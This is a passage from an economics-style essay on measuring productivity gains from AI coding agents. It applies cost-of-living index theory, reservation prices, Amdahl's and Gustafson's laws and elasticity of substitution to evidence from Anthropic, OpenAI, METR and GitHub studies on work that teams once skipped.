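Both bear on how much less people must now spend to be as well off as before. In 1924 the Russian economist Konüs defined the true cost-of-living index as the least a household must spend to reach a given standard of living at the new prices, divided by the least it would have had to spend at the old prices. Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, gives the proof that this index, taken at the old standard of living, cannot exceed the Laspeyres index. The old basket still provides that standard, but switching toward whatever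 has become cheaper may provide it for less. By the same reasoning, the Paasche index cannot exceed the true index at the new standard. Diewert's chapter is a draft for the manual on price-index theory that the IMF (2025) and five other organizations later published, so the result behind METR's inequality is well established in price statistics.

The old and new baskets give the most different estimates when people start buying a good they didn't buy before. Cunningham imagines an invention that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. People spent almost nothing on gold before, so the gain measured with the old basket is almost zero. Now suppose they start buying things made of gold and soon spend 1% of their income on them. At the old price, those things would have cost a full year's income, so measured with the new basket, the invention seems to have doubled everybody's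 income. Neither number is right. Gold is a luxury at its old price and a substitute for steel and bronze at its new one, so you need the whole demand curve to work out what the invention is worth.

In 1940, the economist John Hicks suggested a way to value new goods. Before a product exists, nobody buys it, just as nobody would if its price were high enough. Hicks proposed using the lowest such price, now known as the reservation price, as the product's price in the earlier period, so that ordinary index methods work again. The practical problem is determining these prices, according to *Experimental Economics and the New Goods Problem* (Diewert, Fox and Schreyer, 2019), and researchers have adapted the theory of household demand to estimate them.

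The human time needed for a skipped task usually costs far more than the task's reservation price. The dashboard would have cost $1,200 in human time, but the team would have turned it down at any price over $500. Valued at reservation prices instead of human cost, the three returned tasks count as about 25 hours of engineering rather than 60. Reservation prices also lower estimated uplift. Suppose a team spends a tenth of its week on returned tasks that agents make ten times as fast, and the rest of its work is unaffected. Uplift on new tasks is then $0.9 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.9$. If the reservation price of the returned tasks was only twice their current cost, uplift is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1.1$. This is still an upper limit on uplift in value. The team would have skipped the tasks at the reservation price too, so the proof works as before.

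Reservation prices may be easier to find for tasks than for products, because a team can experiment on itself. Cunningham proposes listing possible tasks and asking people which they would choose with AI and which without. He also proposes adding an artificial delay, such as five minutes of solving CAPTCHAs, and watching which tasks people then drop. If someone drops a task to avoid a five-minute delay, the task is worth at most five minutes more to them than the time it already takes. He only proposes these experiments in his draft, and the results could differ a lot between teams.

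### Faster computers and larger problems

Computer scientists argued over the same choice of basket in the 1980s, when machines with hundreds of processors appeared. Gene Amdahl had pointed out in 1967 that some steps of a program must run one after another, so extra processors can't speed them up. If those serial steps take a share $s$ of the running time on one processor, the rest takes a share $p = 1 - s$, and the machine has $N$ processors, then

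$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{s + p/N}$$

This formula is now called Amdahl's law. It assumes that the program does the same work on both machines, so it matches uplift on old tasks. With $s = 0.5$ and $N = 2$ it gives 1.33, the +33% from METR's first example. However large $N$ is, the speedup can't exceed $1/s$, which is why uplift on old tasks stopped short of +100% in the table of pull requests.

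Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speedups of between 1,016 and 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories in the US. The programs simulated stress in a beam, waves on a surface and the flow of a fluid. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of each run was serial, and with shares like that Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of only about 110 to 200. Gustafson's explanation was that hardly anyone runs the same problem on a bigger machine. Scientists who get more processors use a finer grid or simulate more steps in time, until the run takes about as long as they are prepared to wait. He therefore kept the running time fixed and calculated how long the larger problem would have taken on one processor:

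$$\text{scaled speedup} = s' + p'N$$

Here $s'$ and $p'$ are the shares of time on the parallel machine. The formula gives uplift on new tasks. With $s' = p' = 0.5$, the uplift is 1.5 for METR's first example and 3 for the second. METR does the same calculation for the small website.

Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, showed that Gustafson's formula is equivalent to Amdahl's, although Gustafson thought he had found an exception to Amdahl's law. The confusion came from treating the serial shares in the two formulas, $s$ and $s'$, as the same number. In Shi's example, a run on ten processors spends six seconds on serial steps and four on parallel ones. The serial share is 0.6, which gives a speedup of 4.6 in Gustafson's formula but only about 1.6 in Amdahl's. On one processor, however, the same program would take 46 seconds, of which six, or 13%, are serial. With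 that share, Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6.

Both sides get the same speedup when they count the same work. They disagree about which work to count, and Gustafson was right that people change what they run when they have more processors. But he still weights every extra grid point by the time it would have taken on one processor. A simulation with a thousand times as many points is probably not a thousand times as useful, or at least nobody thought it was worth the wait on the old machine.

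Shi's correction also applies to estimates of AI's effect, which can easily combine a share of time from one list of tasks with a speedup from another. METR finds this problem in Tamkin and McCrory's (2025) estimate that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by roughly 17%. Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of O\*NET tasks, weighted by wages, and estimated from transcripts that it cuts the time for a task by 80%, a fivefold speedup. Multiplying 0.11 by $\ln 5$, as in Hulten's theorem, gives about 17%.

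METR thinks the result is more likely too high than too low, even though its weights come from the old work mix. The 80% comes from requests people sent to Claude, and they were more likely to send requests that Claude handles well. One of METR's examples is a request to translate a paragraph into French, which probably falls under an interpreter's O\*NET task of rewriting legal documents, scientific works and news reports in other languages. Claude may well translate a paragraph five times as fast as a person, but that doesn't mean it speeds up everything interpreters used to do under that heading by the same factor. METR notes that if people move toward the requests with the biggest speedups within each heading, an arbitrarily large speedup on the observed requests is consistent with almost no gain in value. A team that weights its old tickets by hours and multiplies them by speedups from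 this month's agent logs would make the same mistake.

### When the order reverses

The left half of the inequality depends on people choosing well with AI, and the right half depends on their having chosen well before it. Diewert acknowledges that a major objection to this approach in economics is that it assumes ideal choices. He replies that people do at least buy more of what gets cheaper, and that the theory formalizes this.

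Returned work can be worth more than its human hours would cost if the team was wrong to skip it before AI. Suppose the tests for the stable module were worth $9,000, but everybody found them too boring to write. By the rule, the team should have written them by hand for $6,000. An agent now writes them for $700, so the team gains $8,300, which is more than the $5,300 difference between the human and agent costs. In this case, uplift in value can exceed uplift on new tasks. This seriously weakens the argument that skipped work is always of low value, probably most of all for work that is useful but tedious.

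METR gives several reasons why the order may fail in practice. The simplest is that people have mistaken beliefs about uplift. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their time by 40 percentage points on average. Suppose the engineer from the earlier example believes that AI makes pull requests much faster, when it speeds up only documents, halving the time they take. The engineer finishes four documents in two hours and six pull requests in six hours. Those would have taken ten hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is +25%. The old list of four documents and four pull requests would now take six hours, so uplift on old tasks is +33%, higher than on new tasks.

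Learning causes a similar distortion. Someone who gives agents unsuitable work this month to find out what they can do will have little to show for it, and any benefit will come later. Incentives matter too because, as METR points out, it is very difficult to reward people for being as productive as possible. An engineer may have an agent build a dashboard because it is fun to build or looks good in a demonstration. The inequality then holds for the engineer, to whom the dashboard is worth its cost, but the company may have gained nothing.

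The assumption that the objective scales in proportion is also doubtful. If each further pull request matters less than the last, a day's results might be worth only the square root of what METR's formula gives. The engineer would make the same choices as before, but value would rise by only 19%, less than the 33% uplift on old tasks. The alternative definition, in hours, would still give 41%, because without AI the engineer would need 41% more time to match the new results. The 19% is the right figure for an employer who wants to know how much better the results are, and the 41% is right for someone who wants to know how many extra hours AI is equivalent to.

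Teams don't scale everything in proportion either. A team with twice the people would probably run more than twice as many ablations but still need only one dashboard for its training runs. Diewert says evidence from consumer statistics contradicts the assumption that spending on every good grows in step with income, though it may be an acceptable approximation within a narrow group of goods. *Consumer Welfare Under Individual Heterogeneity* (2023) reviews work showing that the usual price indexes are biased when the assumption fails. The bias depends on whether prices fall most for the goods that people buy more of as they get richer. If agents make ablations cheap and a larger team would put more of its effort into ablations, AI is worth more to that team after it has grown.

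Without proportional scaling, uplift on old tasks is still a lower limit for the uplift in value at the old level of results, and uplift on new tasks is still an upper limit for the uplift at the new level. Konüs also proved that at some level between the two, the true index lies between Laspeyres and Paasche, whichever of them is larger. So even people who choose perfectly may have a lower uplift on new tasks than on old ones, and an analyst who sees that order can't conclude that somebody made a mistake.

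### When a skipped task was valuable

The argument that skipped work had little value depends on pricing an hour of engineering at $150. A team with fixed hours that only takes on tasks worth at least $400 an hour could skip a ten-hour task worth almost $4,000.

Take the task from the previous section that was worth $3,000 and needed ten hours by hand. Suppose an agent can now do it for $50 and one hour of somebody's time. That hour could otherwise have brought in $400, so the team gains $2,550. An analyst who priced the hours at the salary rate of $150 would report a saving of $1,500 minus $200, or $1,300, which is about half the true gain. Pricing them at the bar of $400 gives an apparent saving of $3,550, which is more than the true gain, as usual. The inequality holds in hours, but it can fail in dollars if the hours are converted at the wrong rate.

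A high bar also makes supervision more expensive. The three returned tasks on the invented list need six hours of people's time and $350 of inference and compute. At $400 an hour, the gain from them is $4,000 minus $2,400 minus $350, which is $1,250, down from $2,750. So a team with a high bar may have more valuable skipped work and still gain less from any particular dashboard.

Some tasks were skipped because no person could have finished them in time. Suppose a large training run starts to behave oddly in the evening, and the team must decide by morning whether to stop it. Reading all the logs would take one engineer 30 hours, or $4,500 of labor. If the answer could save $50,000 of compute, the analysis was worth far more than the labor, but nobody could finish it overnight. An agent that does it by morning creates most of that $50,000 in value, but a count of human-equivalent hours would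 credit it with only 30 hours. METR's survey report gives a related warning that questions about speed can miss cases where AI makes higher-value tasks possible.

The best clue to a returned task's worth is often how far its cost had to fall before the team took it up. If the bar stays at $400 per hour of human time and inference costs little, a task that returned when its human time dropped from ten hours to eight is worth between $3,200 and $4,000. A task that the team still skipped at two hours but took up at one is worth between $400 and $800, even if it would have taken a person a month. Ablations that researchers ran by hand because conference reviewers asked for them were probably near the top of such a range, while thirty dashboards that appear only when each takes 15 minutes are near the bottom.

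## Evidence that skipped work is being done and what it adds

Work that teams used to skip matters for historical weights only if they are now doing a good deal of it. Finished tickets can't show how much they are doing, because a task the team would have skipped without agents looks just like one it would have done anyway. Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from asking the people who did the work to judge whether they would have done it without the agent.

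### What Anthropic's staff reported

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analyzed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. The survey is the source of the earlier figure that 27% of work done with Claude would otherwise have gone undone. Staff gave examples such as interactive dashboards, documentation, tests and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand, similar to the invented team's wish list. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to explore different approaches to the same problem.

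Question 17 of Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked respondents what percentage of their current work with Claude was work that no one would have done if Claude hadn't. They chose one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%. If the researchers averaged the midpoints of the bands, each answer could be off by up to 10 points either way, so the true average behind a figure of 27% could be anywhere from 17% to 37%. Someone who thought the answer was zero would have counted as 10%.

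Respondents also had to decide whether "work" meant hours, tasks or lines of code. A dashboard that takes someone ten minutes to request is a tiny part of their week in hours, but may be most of the code they produce that day. The form had no question about what the extra work was worth.

The 27% applies only to work that involved Claude, which respondents said made up 59% of their work on average. If they meant the same thing by "work" in both answers, about 16% of what they did (27% of 59%) would be missing from a ticket record made without agents.

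The 27% was probably too high for the company as a whole. The form began by asking for the respondent's name, and every respondent worked for Anthropic, which sells Claude. Of the 132 respondents, 68 answered a post in the company's Slack channels, and the other 64 were about a third of those the researchers messaged directly. Anthropic acknowledges that people with strong feelings about Claude may have been more likely to answer, and that some may have exaggerated its benefits. But the best models available at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and agents have improved a lot since then, so the share could well be higher today.

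The survey also asked how Claude affected the time people spent on each kind of task and the amount they produced. In almost every category, time fell a little and output rose by more. People can therefore spend slightly less time on debugging in total while getting much more of it done, which is what we would expect if people were now doing tasks they used to skip and these filled most of the time that agents save. This evidence is fairly weak, though, because both answers were on a five-point scale from "significant decrease" to "significant increase", and nobody knows whether a step on one scale is as large as a step on the other. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether people put the saved time into more engineering, reviewing Claude's output or something else.

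Some respondents spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude. Most of them blamed the debugging and cleanup described earlier, but one said Claude helped them persist with tasks they would once have given up on immediately, and another did more thorough testing. These two respondents' extra hours also went to work that used to be skipped, but a study that measured only time savings would count them as a failure of the tool.

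### What people hand to agents

Logs of agent use don't depend on anyone's memory. When Anthropic sorted its Claude Code transcripts by type, 8.6% of the tasks in August 2025 were fixes for "papercuts", minor annoyances that people say they would normally put off. These fixes ranged from terminal shortcuts to tools for visualizing performance. The pre-training team, which helps train Claude, used 54.6% of its Claude Code sessions to build new features, which often meant running extra experiments. These experiments are the study's closest evidence on the skipped ablations, though the transcripts don't show which ones the team would have run anyway.

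Between February and August 2025, new features went from 14.3% to 36.9% of Claude Code use at Anthropic, and code design and planning went from 1.0% to 9.9%. These are shares of the work people gave to Claude, which can change even if the team's mix of work doesn't. If a team that has always spent 40 hours a week on new code starts handing that code to an agent, new code will surge in the agent's log even though the team builds the same features as before. Anthropic also sampled the transcripts in a way that reveals only relative changes, so the figures don't show how much more feature work got done.

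Use of Claude Code outside the company has also shifted. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classified about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%. Operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing documents and analyzing data together roughly doubled to about 20%. Weights based on the October sessions would have described April's use poorly.

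Anthropic also estimates that the average session became about a quarter more valuable over those months, measuring value by what the same work would cost on a freelance marketplace. This human cost overstates what returned work such as the invented dashboard is worth. The estimate would rise if people moved to more valuable work, but also if they moved to work that used to be too expensive to bother with. Anthropic calls the prices coarse and uses them mainly to compare tasks over time, but that doesn't remove this problem.

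### Agent-workdays and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI was much further along, according to figures it published in September 2026. As of mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, counting eight hours of agent runtime as a workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The most active tenth of researchers each used more than $7,000 of tokens a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, enough to pay for about 47 hours of engineering at $150 an hour.

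An agent-workday isn't equivalent to a human workday, because an agent may do in ten minutes what takes a person all afternoon, or spend hours repeating a failed attempt. Even if the two were equal, the ratio wouldn't show whether agents were doing work people already did or work they used to skip. OpenAI quotes the same 3.1 in an account of its business, under the heading "More work becomes worth doing". The number doesn't establish that claim, though it may be true, and OpenAI earns more when customers find more for its models to do.

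The number of experiments is a better sign that researchers are now doing work they used to skip. According to OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Use of Codex, the company's coding agent, grew over the same period, but so did the available compute, by a significant amount. Some of the extra experiments were probably run because engineers no longer had to set them up by hand, and others because there were now enough chips to run them. Only the first group can be attributed to agents, and the count doesn't separate the two.

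A restriction on OpenAI's research gives a rough idea of how many experiments were waiting for chips. On August 7, the company limited where researchers could run its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the share of chips given to Astra-class models in the training workloads that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2%, while use by other models rose by 17.2% and made up for about 85% of the drop. Those figures imply that total use fell by only about 2%. Some researchers may have moved the same experiments to a different model, but colleagues also told OpenAI's analysts that researchers were finding other uses for the compute. So there seems to have been a queue of experiments that were worth running but had been passed over for better ones, and cheaper labor alone would not have got them run because they were waiting for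 chips.

OpenAI also sorted the tokens (chunks of text that a model reads and writes) used by its researchers' agents into Epoch AI's categories of AI research work. In January 2026, most tokens went to research and infrastructure code. By August, use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring of runs. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the total.

The growth in technical help seems to be mostly work that people used to do and agents now do. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the difference. People used to answer those questions, so they weren't skipped tasks. But people may also be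 asking more questions. One Anthropic employee reported asking far more than before and taking 80–90% of them to Claude. Some of the extra questions would have been too trivial to interrupt a colleague with, so they are small tasks that would once have been skipped.

Agents' work at OpenAI still needs people's attention. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, according to an AI classifier that reads the sessions. OpenAI also warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as these measures have, because compute and the tasks hardest to automate will hold it back.

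### Two large jobs that agents brought back

Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's API, the interface other programs use to access its models, by a factor of one thousand. The company says this work "simply wouldn't have happened otherwise", and the engineer in charge estimated that it would have taken a person four years.

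At 2,000 working hours a year, four years is 8,000 hours, or ten hours per fix, which would cost $1.2 million at $150 an hour. If the engineer spent all of April on the project, uplift on new tasks that month was 48. The value of the thousandfold reduction in errors is much less certain, because it depends on how common the errors were and how many customers they affected. Engineers had left these bugs alone, so if they chose sensibly, fixing them all was worth less than four years of someone's time. A few of the bugs may have caused most of the errors, in which case a person could have gotten much of the benefit in a few weeks.

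The second case is better documented. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using agents to translate Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun kept crashing and leaking memory because of mistakes that Rust's compiler would mostly catch. It had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and Sumner merged the result after 11 days. The work cost about $165,000 at public prices.

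Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, during which the team couldn't have fixed bugs or added features. He says they would never have done it, and that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the same kind of bug forever. At $150 an hour, the engineers' labor would have cost $900,000. If Sumner worked 12 hours on each of the 11 days, his own time adds about $20,000 to the agents' bill, for a total near $185,000, so the port was probably worth at least that much to the team. The upper limit is less clear. Porting by hand would have meant a year without new features as well as $900,000 in salary, so the port may have been worth more than $900,000.

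The rewrite brought benefits, though their value is hard to estimate. The Rust version fixes 128 bugs that occur in the old one and runs 2–5% faster in Sumner's benchmarks. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times in one process, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. The translation also introduced 19 known new bugs, all since fixed. Claude Code now runs on the Rust version, which Willison confirmed by finding 563 Rust file names in the copy on his computer. Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise, Sumner writes, "barely anyone noticed".

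Two features made the project unusually suitable for agents. Bun's tests, which made over a million checks, were in a third language, TypeScript, so the team could run them unchanged on the new code. Sumner also had separate copies of Claude review every change without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. A project with few tests would have needed far more human review and, like the invented refactor, might have stayed skipped.

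Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that hadn't been publicly released. He and the engineer who supervised the API fixes each estimated how long their own project would have taken people. Companies tend to write about their successes, so these two jobs show that agents can do big, useful tasks that would otherwise be skipped, but not how common such tasks are.

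### Agents in public code

Public code offers a much larger sample. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 129,134 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents, such as a credit as co-author of a change, and estimates that between 15.85% and 22.60% of projects use them. These agents had become common only in the first half of 2025. Anthropic says the share of projects with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

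GitHub recorded roughly one billion commits, or saved sets of code changes, in 2025. Anthropic puts the rate in mid-2026 at 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. This fourteenfold increase doesn't show an equal increase in useful work. The Bun port alone produced about 6,500 commits in 11 days, partly because Sumner told the agents to commit individual files as they went so they wouldn't overwrite one another's changes. Porting it by hand would probably have taken far fewer commits and given users the same program.

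*Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* tracks code after it enters a project. Its main finding is that code from agents has more churn than code from people, meaning that developers rewrite or delete more of it over time. Agents may write worse code, which would raise the maintenance part of agent cost. But some of the difference could come from the tasks. A typical returned task is a quick script that somebody wants for a week, and deleting it afterwards does no harm. A fair comparison would need to match agent and human changes by purpose, since a team that uses agents for throwaway tools and people for core systems would see more churn in the agents' code even if both wrote equally well.

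### Speed and value in METR's survey

METR's survey of technical workers is the most direct attempt to measure what the extra work adds. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times the value. METR defined value broadly, as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers.

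METR asked respondents how long last month's results would have taken without AI. It also asked about value in two other ways. Respondents estimated how many equally skilled copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have delivered without AI. Someone who would have needed two months for last month's results should give a fraction of about half, but the answers on time and on the fraction didn't match as well as METR intended. Many people evidently find it hard to put a number on value.

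METR looked closely at some of the largest claims, from seven people who put their gain in value at ten times or more in at least two answers. It was confident that the two whose public work it could see had overstated their gains. A third seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity or speed than in value. METR's own staff reported lower gains than any other group, probably because they knew about earlier findings that people overestimate the effect of AI.

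The gap between speed and value fits the idea of Cadillac tasks, but it is a poor guide to how much returned work people do, because it also depends on how long that work would have taken by hand. Suppose somebody spends a fraction $f$ of the week on returned tasks that would have taken 30 times as long by hand and are worth only slightly more than the time they now take, and works $k$ times as fast on everything else. The speed figure is then $30f + k(1-f)$ and the value figure is about $f + k(1-f)$, so the gap is about $29f$. If speed is 3 and value is 2, $f$ is only about 3.4%, or roughly an hour and a half of a 40-hour week. If the returned tasks would have taken five times as long by hand, the gap is about $4f$, and $f$ must be about a quarter of the week.

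The median respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. The first figure is close to the 32% speedup that developers perceived in METR's experiment from early 2025. METR thinks speed and value were closer together then because AI didn't seem to change which tasks those developers did. That would make sense if the gap between speed and value opens only as the mix of work changes. But the developers in that experiment greatly overestimated their speedup, and survey respondents looking back a year later may have made the same mistake.

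In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research employees, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. Because of that restriction, the estimate should measure uplift on old tasks. When tasks are well chosen, that is the lowest of the three measures, yet the estimate is higher than METR's figures for both speed and value. Anthropic expects the true uplift to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition. It also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

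### From code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured what happens to the extra code using activity data rather than opinions. They combined public GitHub data on more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks. The result is the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

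| What the developer produces | After adopting all three |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers who took up every kind of tool wrote 17 times as much code and shipped about 30% more releases, which are versions of the software packaged for users. The tools weren't assigned at random, and a developer may adopt an agent just as a busy project begins, which would bias the estimates. The matching should remove much of that bias, and the economists also checked their method by applying it to coding tools without AI. Their estimates are probably more reliable than the surveys, but they measure how much software was produced and provide little direct evidence of its value.

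Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of software production combines the output of the stage before it with new effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what belongs in a release. If the output of one stage grows by a factor $A$ and the effort at the next stage stays fixed, the output of the next stage grows by

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

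Here $\theta$ measures how much a stage depends on its input, so 1% more input raises its output by about $\theta$%. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, describes how readily effort moves toward a kind of work that has become cheaper. When $\sigma$ is below 1, extra code is a poor replacement for review, and the share of time spent on the cheaper work falls. Demirer and colleagues estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, so $\rho = -3$.

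Suppose $\theta$ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration. Doubling the code then raises the output of the next stage by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, which is also the most that any amount of code could add. One more stage like this reduces the 26% gain to 10%. The economists call their assumption of fixed effort a significant simplification, and in reality developers who have plenty of code will spend more of their time on review. But the example shows how a huge increase in code can lead to a small increase in finished software, even if the new code is as useful as the old.

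Demirer and colleagues also followed new programs on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased on any of the four, and the share that fail to reach even a modest audience has grown. The additional apps look like the dashboards that a team builds only when each takes 15 minutes. But Demirer and colleagues point out that people also need time to find and adopt new apps, and their data can't separate this explanation from poor quality.

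### Reasons for the gap other than low value

Every estimate that work would otherwise have gone undone, from the 27% to the three engineers' year on Bun, is a judgment by people who did or supervised the work with AI. METR's speed and value figures are also self-reported. The GitHub records and agent logs don't rely on self-reports, but they show only that output has grown and its composition has changed. So there is fairly good evidence that activity has grown a lot and results only modestly, but the reason is still unclear.

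Low-value returned work and a shortage of reviewers would each produce this gap, but they have opposite implications for how much agents are worth. If the extra code isn't worth much, a team loses little by not reviewing it. If reviewers are the constraint, valuable changes are waiting in a queue, and another hour of review would add more to the finished product than it used to. Anthropic reports that human review became a new bottleneck as it produced more code, and that it has far more new ideas, tools and simulations than it has the capacity to pursue. Both explanations could easily be true at once, since many mildly useful proposals take up the same reviewers that the best ones need.

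Releases are also a crude measure of value. The Bun port added about a million lines in a single pull request. Measured by commits, it was one of the most productive fortnights any software team has had, but it reaches users as one ordinary update. Neither count reflects the 128 bugs it fixed. A developer who uses agents to put twice as many improvements into each release would show no gain in the last row of the table.

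Much of the work that interests AI developers is never released. Demirer and colleagues note that their data omit software that companies use only internally, which would include a dashboard for comparing training runs. An ablation may never become a product either. It is valuable because it helps the team choose a method, and if it persuades them to drop a bad idea, they may end up with less code and fewer releases on record than if they had not run it.

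## Where the freed human time goes

Historical weights would go out of date even for a team with no skipped work, because agents free people's time, which they then spend on other work. In the invented week, new code and tests took 50 of the team's 100 hours, and agents can now do both. If all 50 freed hours went to debugging and design, which agents can't yet do acceptably, those two would fill the whole week, but they have only half the total weight in the old tickets.

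If code takes less of their time, people may instead ask for so much more of it that specifying and checking it fills more of the week than writing it used to. Whether they do depends on how well extra code can make up for missing debugging and design.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, $\varepsilon$ (the $\sigma$ in Demirer and colleagues' model of software production), measures this. Suppose each piece of code takes 1% less time, while other work takes as long as before. If the team then produces 2% more code relative to everything else, the elasticity is 2. The team's time on code, relative to its other work, rises by about 1%, because it makes 2% more pieces at 1% less time each. If it produces only 0.5% more code, the elasticity is 0.5 and the relative time falls by about 0.5%. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, the two effects cancel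 and the relative time stays the same, which is why METR's engineer kept spending half the day on pull requests however fast they became.

Cunningham works out what happens after a large speedup if people divide their time to get the most output. When AI makes one kind of work $\beta$ times as fast, the ratio of time on that work to time on other work changes by a factor of $\beta^{\varepsilon-1}$. If the sped-up work used to take a share $s$ of the week, its new share is

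$$\frac{s\,\beta^{\varepsilon-1}}{(1-s) + s\,\beta^{\varepsilon-1}}$$

Suppose people in the invented team still supervise code and tests but get through them five times as fast. Then $s$ is 50% and $\beta$ is 5. With an elasticity of 0.5, $\beta^{\varepsilon-1}$ is about 0.45, and the new share is 0.224 divided by 0.724, or 31%.

| Elasticity | Code and tests | Debugging and design |
|---|---|---|
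| 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 83% | 17% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the 31 hours the team spends on code and tests produce as much as 155 hours did by hand. A team can therefore produce three times as much code while spending less of its week on it.

The elasticity also determines how much the speedup is worth. In Cunningham's model, output changes by a factor of

$$\left[(1-s) + s\,\beta^{\varepsilon-1}\right]^{1/(\varepsilon-1)}$$

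He tabulates the gain from a fivefold speedup on 10% of a person's work. The answer depends on whether the 10% is the share of time before AI or after it:

| Elasticity | Gain if the old share was 10% | Gain if the new share is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 400.0% | Not possible |

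Perfect complements are only useful in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and Amdahl's law then gives the gain from the old share. Perfect substitutes can replace each other completely, so people would spend all their time on whichever became faster, and a new share of 10% could not occur. Between these extremes, the gain from an old share of 10% grows with the elasticity, because people can move more of their effort into the faster work. The gain from a new share of 10% shrinks as the elasticity rises, because it implies that people used to spend a smaller share of their time on this work, about 20% at an elasticity of 0.5 and only about 2% at 2.

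Fixed shares are a common assumption. METR notes that the 17% productivity estimate for the Claude chatbot, discussed earlier, is based on an assumed elasticity of 1.

The formula fails for tasks the team used to skip. Their $s$ is zero, so their new share is zero for any speedup and any finite elasticity, and the formula predicts that they will never be done. The thirty dashboards don't fit any single elasticity either. The team builds none until one takes less than half an hour, and then it builds all thirty. At 15 minutes each they take 7.5 hours, but if the time then falls to five minutes, the team still wants only thirty, and the total drops to 2.5 hours. The elasticity is in effect infinite at the half-hour mark and zero below it. Cunningham and Whitfill draw the demand for such tasks as an L, and in his notes Cunningham calls the elasticity of substitution "not useful" for studying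 them.

A very small old share is nearly as bad. Suppose some kind of work became ten times as fast and now takes 10% of the week. If it took 1% of the week before, the elasticity is about 2 and output rises by about 10%. If it took 0.1%, the elasticity is about 3 and output rises by about 5%. A timesheet is hardly precise enough to separate these cases, because the old shares differ by only about 20 minutes in a 40-hour week. An elasticity is therefore best used only for work the team already did a lot of. The decision rule, applied task by task, is a better guide to which skipped tasks come back.

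### What the elasticity might be in AI development

Anthropic's figure of eight times as much merged code per engineer gives a rough clue. METR published a note in which one of its researchers, Thomas Kwa, works backwards from that figure, assuming that people spent half their time on code before AI and that AI speeds up nothing else. The growth in code equals the speedup multiplied by the change in time spent on code, so each elasticity implies one speedup and one new share of time:

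| Elasticity | Share of time on code now | Speedup on code | Uplift in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5% | 114 | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 23.3 | 2.75 |
| 0.7 | 32% | 12.5 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 50% | 8.0 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 83% | 4.8 | 2.91 |

Kwa concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5, because he finds it implausible that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time on code and reasonable to believe that the speedup is below 23. He stresses that the uplift depends little on the elasticity. But for historical weights, the share of time spent on code matters more, and it could be anywhere from 17% to 83%, so knowing that code grew eightfold hardly narrows down the new work mix.

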